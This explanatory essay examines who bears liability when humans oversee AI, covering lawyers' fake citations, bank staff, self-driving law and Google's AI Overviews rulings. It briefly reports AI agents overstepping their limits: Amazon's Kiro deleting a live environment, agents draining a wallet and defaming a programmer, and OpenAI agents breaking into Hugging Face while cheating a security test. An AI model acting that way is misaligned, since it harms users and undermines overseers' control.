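A lawyer who cites an invented case is seldom in a moral crumple zone, because she usually has the knowledge, time and authority to catch the error. She can look the case up in a few minutes, delete the citation without asking anyone, and ask the court for more time if she needs it. Nobody else has more control over what goes into the brief. The comparison with Three Mile Island is unfair because the operators there had no similarly quick way to learn that the valve was open.

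Courts have also imposed many of their harsher penalties for what lawyers did after someone noticed the errors. A Colorado lawyer discovered his fake citations before a hearing, did not tell the judge, and then falsely blamed a legal intern, who would have become the moral crumple zone if the lie had worked. He was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it. Vaquill reports that in February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and told her she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

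A lawyer can be fined for an AI tool's error even when the tool comes from a trusted supplier. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal* (2025), a lawyer who had cited a non-existent case said he had used Lexis+ AI, a product from LexisNexis, one of the main legal research companies. The judge fined him, saying that relying on a reputable tool in good faith "is no excuse". LexisNexis had warned users to check any citation that came without a link. Unlike many makers' warnings, this one would have taken only a few minutes to follow.

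Checking takes longer when the AI cites a real case but describes it wrongly. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the appeals court for the western states fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Steptoe, a law firm, quotes the court as saying that a competent lawyer cannot stop at checking that the citations are real and "must also read and reason". That fairly describes a lawyer's job, but reading every case in full could take most of the time the AI saved. A junior lawyer whose firm has halved the hours for a brief because "the AI does the research" would be in a position much closer to that of the credit officer with two minutes per file.

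Firms can protect themselves in ways that their lawyers can't. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist and responded by removing the quotation marks. The court did not penalize his firm, because it had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, but it ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. He has little claim to sympathy, since he chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. But training would protect a firm just as well if the firm then gave its lawyers too little time to apply it.

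### A name for every agent

Companies that use AI agents have to decide who is accountable for the work, a question that courts have already answered for lawyers. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group recommended in September 2026 that companies "name a human accountable for every decision". They also recommended governing the whole system, including the developers who built the agent and the company that uses it. The two recommendations are compatible in principle, but the first is much easier to follow. A company can name someone in an afternoon, while governing the whole system takes months and may mean telling a senior manager that the product isn't ready.

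*From Tool to Agent* (2026), by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee, looks at what it is like to be that person. They interviewed 16 American workers, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management, who had all used an AI system for decisions at work for at least three months. The AI had a different role in each field:

- In healthcare it was an assistant. It suggested a diagnosis or flagged something odd, and the clinician made the decision and answered for it.
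- In finance it was an arbiter. It approved or refused an application, and the worker had to explain the result to the customer.
- In management it was a manager. Its schedule or allocation of work became the default, and anyone who wanted to do something else had to justify it.

The finance workers have the least control. The credit officer can refuse to sign, but these workers pass on a decision they can't change and may not understand. One said that the system "kind of leaves us in the dark". By the crumple zone test, they have accountability without authority. They are not obviously liable, because their duty is to explain the decision and nobody claims that they made it. They mostly face the customer's anger, though a complaint about a bad explanation could still end up in their file.

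The workers in the management group have the authority to depart from the AI's plan but feel they must justify using it. One told the researchers that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". Home Office officials who have to explain only their rejections would probably recognise this feeling.

The study covered only sixteen people, chosen for contrast, so it can show that these arrangements exist but not how common they are. Each AI role appeared in only one field, so it is also impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the AI's role and how much from working in a bank or a hospital. The researchers did not speak to the managers who bought the systems, who might have described the workers' authority differently.

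An agent that carries out a long task adds another difficulty. SmarterArticles describes a paper in *Digital Society* that calls it a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of a workflow. One model might draft a plan, another look up the data and a third program make the payment, and a person then approves the result. If there are five steps, each right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, about one task in ten contains a mistake, and the approver may see only the finished product.

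The paper offers a conceptual framework, not a measurement, and the cascade is not inevitable. Software can log every step, while most human committees don't, so an investigator may find it easier to trace an agent's mistake than a department's. Logs help establish responsibility afterwards, but they don't help the person who had to approve the payment in time. An essay on AIhub argues that agents can act faster than any human overseer can step in.

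### Amazon's "user error"

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, had an outage. The *Financial Times* later reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that it lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this outage and another were "small but entirely foreseeable".

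Amazon published a rebuttal saying the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual changes. The outage had affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon also called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

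The two accounts of the December outage contradict each other less than their tone suggests. Amazon did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. It argued that somebody had given the agent more access than it should have had. That is a real human mistake, but it does not mean the AI had nothing to do with the outage. Gizmodo pointed out that an AI agent made the error, even though a person could have made the same one.

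The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator, with no compulsory review by a second person. Someone above the engineer at the keyboard had presumably accepted that arrangement, although "user error" suggests that the engineer was at fault. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that management had also set a target for 80% of developers to use the tool every week and was tracking their progress. Amazon also sells Kiro to customers, so it had a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that didn't blame the product.

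Amazon then made peer review compulsory for access to live systems, which is better evidence of the cause than the label is. If Amazon had really thought one careless user was the whole problem, it could have retrained the user and left the rules alone.

A second dispute followed in March 2026. Fortune (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Amazon had called a meeting about a series of outages, some of them linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon responded that only one of the recent incidents had involved an AI tool and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and as a user error, and said its own systems had let the effects spread too far.

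By that account, the engineer made a fairly ordinary commission error. Whether the engineer should have known better depends on whether anything contradicted the AI's advice, and Amazon does not say if anything did. Calling the cause unrelated to AI is odd, since the AI gave the bad advice. But Amazon did accept that its systems had made the damage worse, and said it had updated its internal guidance.

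Neither incident clearly meets the test for a moral crumple zone. Amazon has not named the engineers or announced that it punished them, so there is no evidence that they bore more of the consequences than the people who set the permissions. The public explanation attributed the error to humans, which is how a crumple zone starts, but the remedies addressed more than human error.

### Who could actually have checked?

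The professions differ most in whether the person had a fair chance of catching the mistake.

| | Time to check | Information | Authority to reject | Consequences so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Often short, and a second look takes longer | The scan or patient file, but seldom the AI's reasons | Full | Mainly verdicts from mock jurors |
| Lawyers | Usually enough | Almost everything, in legal databases | Full | Fines, suspensions and published orders |
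| Engineers supervising agents | Possibly seconds, unless the agent has to wait | Partial, because the agent does many steps | Depends on permissions that others may have set | "User error" in Amazon's statements, with no announced penalty |
| Finance staff who explain AI decisions | Makes little difference, since they can't change the result | Little | None | Unhappy customers |

Of the three professions, lawyers have the longest record of penalties, and they were in the best position to check the AI's output. A fair system should work roughly this way, which counts against the idea that the law simply punishes whichever human is nearest.

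Court sanctions are easier to count than workplace penalties, because courts publish their orders and employers do not publish their warnings. When a court fines a lawyer $500 for a fake citation, the case goes into Charlotin's database within weeks. If a bank passes over a loan clerk for promotion because customers complained about refusals that a computer decided, no one outside the bank will record it.

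## Who else could bear the liability?

Overseers rarely choose the system they watch or the hours they work. A bank decides how many files its credit officer reviews in a day, and a developer decides how much to spend on stopping the software from confusing two people with the same name. If liability is meant to prevent harm, it should fall on whoever can do so most cheaply. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the cheapest cost avoider.

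Htin applies the test to AI and argues that a developer can make a system easier to understand for much less than its users would together spend checking its output. That is plausible, but Htin gives no figures. The liable party also has to be able to pay, because people are not much deterred by the threat of losing money they don't have.

### A lending system with 1,000 errors

Suppose several banks use the same lending system. It makes 1,000 harmful errors a year, and each one costs an applicant €10,000. The banks employ 100 overseers, who can catch at most 30% of the errors. Careful checking costs €2 million in staff time. The developer can halve the error rate for €1.5 million a year.

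| | Errors that cause harm | Harm | Cost of precautions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything | 1,000 | €10m | €0 | €10m |
| Overseers check | 700 | €7m | €2m | €9m |
| Developer improves the system | 500 | €5m | €1.5m | €6.5m |
| Both | 350 | €3.5m | €3.5m | €7m |

The best result here is for the developer to improve the system and for nobody to check it, because after the improvement, checking would cost €2 million and prevent only €1.5 million of harm.

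A developer that must pay for the harm will spend €1.5 million to avoid €5 million in damages. If the overseers must pay instead, the developer saves nothing by improving the system, and the total cost can't fall below €9 million.

The overseers might not check either. Under strict liability, each overseer would face €100,000 of claims a year if she did not check and €70,000 if she did. An overseer with savings of €20,000 would lose it all either way, so she has no financial reason to check. Negligence liability would give her a reason, because a careful overseer would owe nothing. But then the applicants harmed by the 700 errors that she and her colleagues could not catch would get nothing from them, and the developer would still have no reason to improve the system.

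If checking cost only €1 million, it would be worthwhile, and the best result would be for both the developer and the overseers to act, at a total cost of €6 million. Protecting the overseers from liability might then make them stop checking, which is the usual objection to protecting them, and the total would rise to €6.5 million. Protecting the developer instead would raise it to €8 million, even if every overseer checked perfectly.

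Liability need not force developers to withdraw useful products, though they often object that it would. In the first version of the example, the improved system costs its developer €6.5 million a year in damages and precautions. If it saves the banks €8 million a year, the developer can raise its price and stay in business. If it saves them only €6 million, and nobody else benefits, withdrawing it is the right decision because it costs more than it saves.

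The objection is stronger when people benefit from a product without paying for it. If a self-driving car hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, its maker would pay for every pedestrian the car hit but receive nothing from those it spared. Lower insurance premiums might persuade buyers to pay more for the car, which would cover part of the difference.

### When it makes sense to blame the user

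In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) use a mathematical model to compare liability for AI developers with liability for AI operators, the people who use the AI to make decisions. They conclude that operator liability can be the better rule only if it gets operators to check the AI's output.

In the model, an expert such as a surgeon chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option is worth V to her, but with probability q it causes a larger harm, H, to somebody else. If that happens, she also suffers a loss, d, from the damage to her reputation and her concern for the victim.

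She can buy advice from an AI before choosing. The advice is reliable with probability ρ and otherwise no better than a coin toss, so the AI is right with probability (1 + ρ)/2. She can check the advice at a cost k, and a check exposes a hallucination with probability m. The developer can spend money to raise ρ, but she can't see whether it has done so.

If the expert is liable, she pays for all the harm her decision causes, so she checks whenever checking is worth the effort. But the developer doesn't invest in accuracy, because it pays no damages and can't charge more for an improvement its customers can't see.

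If the developer is liable and the expert follows the AI without checking, the developer's expected damages are:

q × H × (1 − ρ)/2

The developer can reduce this by raising ρ, so it invests in doing so. The expert now has only d to worry about and may follow bad advice that she would otherwise have checked. Each rule therefore encourages one party to take care and makes the other more careless. If the expert would not check even when liable, making her liable loses the developer's improvements without any benefit.

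Whether operator or developer liability is better can change as the AI improves. When the AI is very unreliable, nobody uses it for risky decisions under either rule. At intermediate reliability, the operator's checking can prevent enough harm to justify making the operator liable. Once the AI is good enough, developer liability is always better, because checking adds little and only a liable developer keeps improving the system.

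De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with a graph based on made-up values. Under their formulas, these values make operator liability better when the AI's accuracy before any new investment is between about 57% and 83%, and developer liability better above that. The expert would be willing to check until the AI was right about 95% of the time. So between about 83% and 95%, making her liable would get her to check, but making the developer liable would still be better.

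In the model, better oversight can also lead to a less accurate AI. When the developer is liable and expects the expert to check the AI's output, each improvement in accuracy saves the developer less money, because the expert would have caught some of the errors anyway. If she catches 80% of hallucinations, the developer's incentive to improve the AI is a fifth of what it would be without checking.

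A compromise would make the developer liable if the expert checked, and the expert liable otherwise. This encourages checking, but some of the checks would be useless. When a decision carries little risk, an expert may check only to pass the liability on. A poor check then suits her better than a good one, because it is less likely to find a problem that she would have to answer for. The credit officer's signature could easily become such a check.

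Several assumptions limit what the model implies for overseers, including that both sides can pay the damages in full and that customers can't see how accurate the AI is. If customers could see this, De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability would be ideal, because the developer could charge more for a better system. Trustworthy public error rates would therefore weaken the case for making developers liable.

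The expert in the model buys the AI, decides how much to check and pays the damages, as a surgeon with her own practice might. At the bank, the employer buys the system and sets the workload, while the credit officer does the checking. The model may therefore support making the bank liable, but it offers very little support for making the officer liable. It also assumes that people can check simply by deciding to, which is less realistic for someone watching a road for three hours.

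### Drivers who no longer have to watch

The UK has passed a law, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, that removes criminal liability from some people in the driving seat. A vehicle passes the Act's "self-driving test" only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally, which means that nobody has to watch the road. Part 2 defines the "user-in-charge" as a person who could take control of an approved car but is not controlling it. She is not criminally liable for the way the car drives itself, for example if it runs a red light.

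Some of the protection continues after she takes over. If the car does something that leads to an offence and she then takes control, she is guilty only if her own driving falls below that of a careful and competent driver. She therefore doesn't become a criminal just because the car hands her control too late to avoid a crash. This protection doesn't stop newspapers from blaming her, as they blamed the pilots of Flight 447.

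The immunity has limits:

- It ends if the car asks her to take over and she has not done so by the end of a set period, unless the offence results from the car breaching certain safety requirements.
- It does not cover unpaid tolls, or an illegally parked car that she has chosen to leave.
- She loses it if she tampers with the car, or knows that someone else has, so that it drives itself where it is not approved to.
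- It covers only the way the car drives, so prosecutors can still charge her with being drunk or having no licence.

The Act also makes it an offence to use an automated vehicle that was obviously in a dangerous state when the user switched the system on. If somebody dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life in prison. A defendant who claims the immunity has to prove that the car was driving itself, so she may depend on data that the manufacturer holds.

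Every approved car must have a company responsible for how it drives, as SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. A vehicle that can drive itself for the whole journey will also have a licensed operator to handle maintenance and breakdowns, according to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

The car has to be safe when nobody is paying attention, so the objection that protected overseers will stop paying attention is weak here. But the same requirement means the Act does not protect people who have to supervise their cars. Kevin Aziz Riad and George McGee were using systems that required supervision, so a law like this would not have protected them.

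The law also doesn't protect anyone in the UK yet. Parliament passed it in May 2024, but CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the system for approving self-driving cars is not expected until the second half of 2027. Lightwood (2026) announced in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government plans to put the safety principles before Parliament in 2027. They would require these cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

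Some other parts of the Act have moved faster. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), companies have been able to apply for permits to run self-driving passenger services since May 2026. From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a car to British users as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless it has official approval. "Autopilot" is not on the list of restricted words, but a separate offence covers marketing likely to mislead people into thinking an unapproved car can drive itself.

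China may adopt a similar approach. A draft traffic law there would make the carmaker liable while a Level 3 system is active, according to Huang (2026) in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*. These systems drive the car in limited conditions but can ask the person to take over.

A British law from 2018, separate from the criminal immunity, covers compensation for crashes. When an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the victim, who does not have to work out whose fault it was. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

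### Was the job possible?

Most overseers, other than drivers of private cars, are employees, so the employer is an obvious alternative. *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (Mayrhofer, 2025) points out that a victim can usually identify a company more easily than the employee who worked with the AI, and that the company usually has more money.

In many countries, vicarious liability already lets victims claim compensation from the employer, but they first have to prove that the employee was careless. Mayrhofer concentrates on the company's own carelessness. Under German law, a company has to select, instruct and supervise its staff with care. It has broadly the same duties for its machines, and it also has to coordinate how people and machines work together. It must do whatever is "possible" and "reasonable", but it does not have to eliminate every risk. Mayrhofer suggests using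 research on automation bias and on excessive distrust of algorithms to work out what is possible and reasonable.

For the woman injured by the automated truck, this would mean arguing that the haulage company should have known a person's attention would weaken after three quiet hours. In some cases, German law presumes that the employer breached its duty unless it proves otherwise. French law is stricter and can make employers pay for their employees' wrongs even when the employers are not at fault.

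Htin proposes a negligence standard based on whether the oversight was feasible. Under it, a company would be negligent if it put a person in charge of checking an AI without designing the job around what people can do. In high-stakes work, the system might have to show when its output was uncertain, and overseers would have to practise dealing with its failures. A judge might have to write down her reasoning before seeing a defendant's risk score, so that the score could not influence it.

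If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume that its developer had been negligent unless the developer proved that it had followed a recognised safety standard. The developer and the company using the AI would both have to monitor it after its release, and the company using it would report serious failures to a central database.

In the credit officer's case, this standard would require the bank to defend assigning her 240 files a day before the argument turned to the 40 seconds she spent. It would not excuse her completely, because she used only a third of the time she had.

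Htin's standard is a proposal, but Texas already has a law that protects developers who follow recognised risk frameworks. The danger is that a company could document every step of a safety framework and still sell a system that nobody can oversee.

A negligence rule can also leave a victim with nobody to sue. Suppose the bank gave its officer plenty of time, the developer followed the best available standard, and the error was impossible to detect. Nobody was negligent, so the applicant bears the loss. Htin accepts this risk partly because strict liability could discourage innovation and make open-source developers pay for misuse they can't control. Those are good reasons to limit strict liability, but the applicant still goes uncompensated. For physical injuries, the EU's Product Liability Directive and the UK's insurance rule can compensate victims without blaming an overseer.

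### Paying the state

*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, proposes a more unusual form of strict liability in which the damages would go to the state instead of the victim.

Suppose two driverless trucks collide, causing £100,000 of damage to each. Under ordinary strict liability, each side pays for the other's truck, so each loses £100,000, while the crash costs £200,000 in total. If one side could have prevented the crash for £150,000, doing so would have been worthwhile overall, but neither side had enough reason to spend more than the £100,000 it stood to lose.

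If each side bears its own damage and also pays the state the amount of the other's, each loses £200,000, the full cost of the crash. Either would therefore spend £150,000 to prevent it. People hurt in crashes would have to rely on their own insurance, a serious drawback for anyone with little insurance.

Shavell's proposal is for roads where nobody drives, so it has no overseers to protect. But lawmakers could adapt it to the problem in De Chiara and colleagues' model, where only one side has a good reason to be careful. The bank could pay the applicant for his loss, and the developer could pay the same amount to the state. The bank would then have a reason to organise proper checking, and the developer would have a reason to improve the system. However, together they would pay for every loss twice, which makes it more likely that a useful product would disappear.

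### Dogs, foxes and wolves

A proposed framework from Harvard compares AI agents to animals. Jordi Weinstock, a law lecturer, developed it with Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph, and explains it in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). It classifies agents by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how far somebody controls them and can answer for them.

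| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: an airline's chatbot offers a discount by mistake | Fox: an agent spreads false rumours about a programmer who rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, also likens systems used to prioritise emergency patients to pit bulls, and says that the hospital or manufacturer could be liable for them. On this analogy, a harmed patient would be more likely to sue the hospital or manufacturer than the nurse who has to approve the system's decisions, because people bitten by a dog normally sue its owner.

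But the framework does not settle who the owner is. A hospital may run a system that one company built and another updates every month, and the difficult part is dividing the blame among the three. Most overseers work with a system that plainly belongs to somebody, so the dispute is over which company should pay and how much.

Weinstock is more worried about harm that nobody can trace to a person, which he imagines happening when thousands of agents give each other orders. His suggestions include a digital "dog collar" that identifies an agent's owner. An agent without one could not enter a banking website. He also suggests that agents might be given some form of legal personhood so that victims could sue the agent itself.

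The collar seems more useful. A victim gains nothing by suing an agent with no money, and the agent's makers could use its legal status to avoid paying. There may also be fewer wolves than the framework suggests. Farrar's example is a group of OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a security test. OpenAI had lost control of the agents, but everybody knew they belonged to OpenAI.

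### "The AI did it" and "you should have checked"

Air Canada tried to shift liability to its chatbot, which had promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*), but a Canadian tribunal disagreed in 2024 and held the airline responsible. Schneier argues that if companies could blame their AI, they would have a perverse incentive to replace human staff with it.

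Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford paper that similarly argues that an AI's autonomy should not create a gap in responsibility.

The California law only stops developers from blaming the machine. A claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. A developer can therefore still blame the person who was supposed to be watching the machine, which is a more dangerous argument for overseers.

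In May 2026, a regional court in Munich rejected a version of that argument (LG München I, 2026). Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had wrongly linked two publishing companies to scams. The court ordered Google to stop making these claims in its AI Overviews, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order is a preliminary injunction, so it does not award the publishers damages.

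Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could check the summaries themselves. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), rejected the argument that users were responsible for checking the facts. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's main reasons: the summaries used new wording, they contained claims found in none of the sources, and victims would otherwise have no legal remedy.

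The cheapest cost avoider test also supports the court's conclusion. If 10,000 people see a false summary and each spends three minutes checking it, they spend 500 hours in total finding an error that Google could correct once. If only half of them checked, it would not help the publishers much, because the other half would still think the publishers were fraudsters.

Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of the summaries contained mistakes, and calculates that this could mean 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That assumes every Google search produces a summary, so the true number is probably lower. Even so, liability for so many errors might make Google withdraw the feature from some searches. Withdrawing it might be an improvement for searches about whether a named company is fraudulent.

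The ruling may not last. Google said it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin judges thought users understood the summaries as information drawn from other websites, so they did not treat the summaries as Google's own commercial statements.

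Even if the Munich ruling survives, it won't automatically protect professional overseers. Someone using a search engine never agreed to check Google's work, whereas a credit officer is paid to check the bank's system. A court could reject Google's defence against the publishers, that users should have checked, and accept the same argument against the credit officer without contradicting itself.

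### Punishing only recklessness

Complete immunity for overseers would go too far, because it would protect a safety driver who watched films all night. A compromise would protect overseers from liability for ordinary negligence but not for recklessness. The truck's overseer would owe nothing if his mind wandered after three uneventful hours, but would still be liable if he ignored a collision alarm to finish a message.

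The difficulty is deciding what counts as reckless. Recklessness depends on knowing about the risk, and an employer can make sure its staff know by having them sign a warning about automation bias. A prosecutor could then describe almost any lapse as ignoring a known danger.

A list of forbidden acts would be clearer. It could include using a personal phone, covering the camera that monitors the driver, or carrying on after feeling drowsy. But a list can miss things. The exceptions in the UK's Act are a list of this kind, and they do not include recklessness in general, so a user-in-charge who sees the car heading for a cyclist and does nothing would apparently keep her immunity if the car had not asked her to take over. For people whose job is to watch, lawmakers could add a rule covering anyone who sees the danger, has time to act and chooses not to.

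Some overseers might be less attentive if they were protected from liability, and no experiment has measured how many. But the drivers in the month-long studies were liable and many got distracted anyway, so removing liability may reduce attention less than the objection implies. A truck's overseer would also still have to stay attentive to protect his own life. If his employer had to pay for his lapses, it would have a stronger reason to shorten his shifts or install a camera that detects when he looks away.

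The employer would also have a stronger reason to sack him. The main risk the credit officer faces is discipline by her employer, which protection from lawsuits does not prevent. To help her, the law would also have to stop the bank from punishing her for missing an error that it had not given her enough time to find.

Private drivers are harder to protect because they have no employer to pay in their place. If the law had excused George McGee and changed nothing else, no one would have been liable for his share of the loss in the Miami case, about $86 million, and the victims could not have settled with him. Protecting drivers like McGee is fair to the people they injure only if an insurer or the manufacturer has to pay the driver's share.
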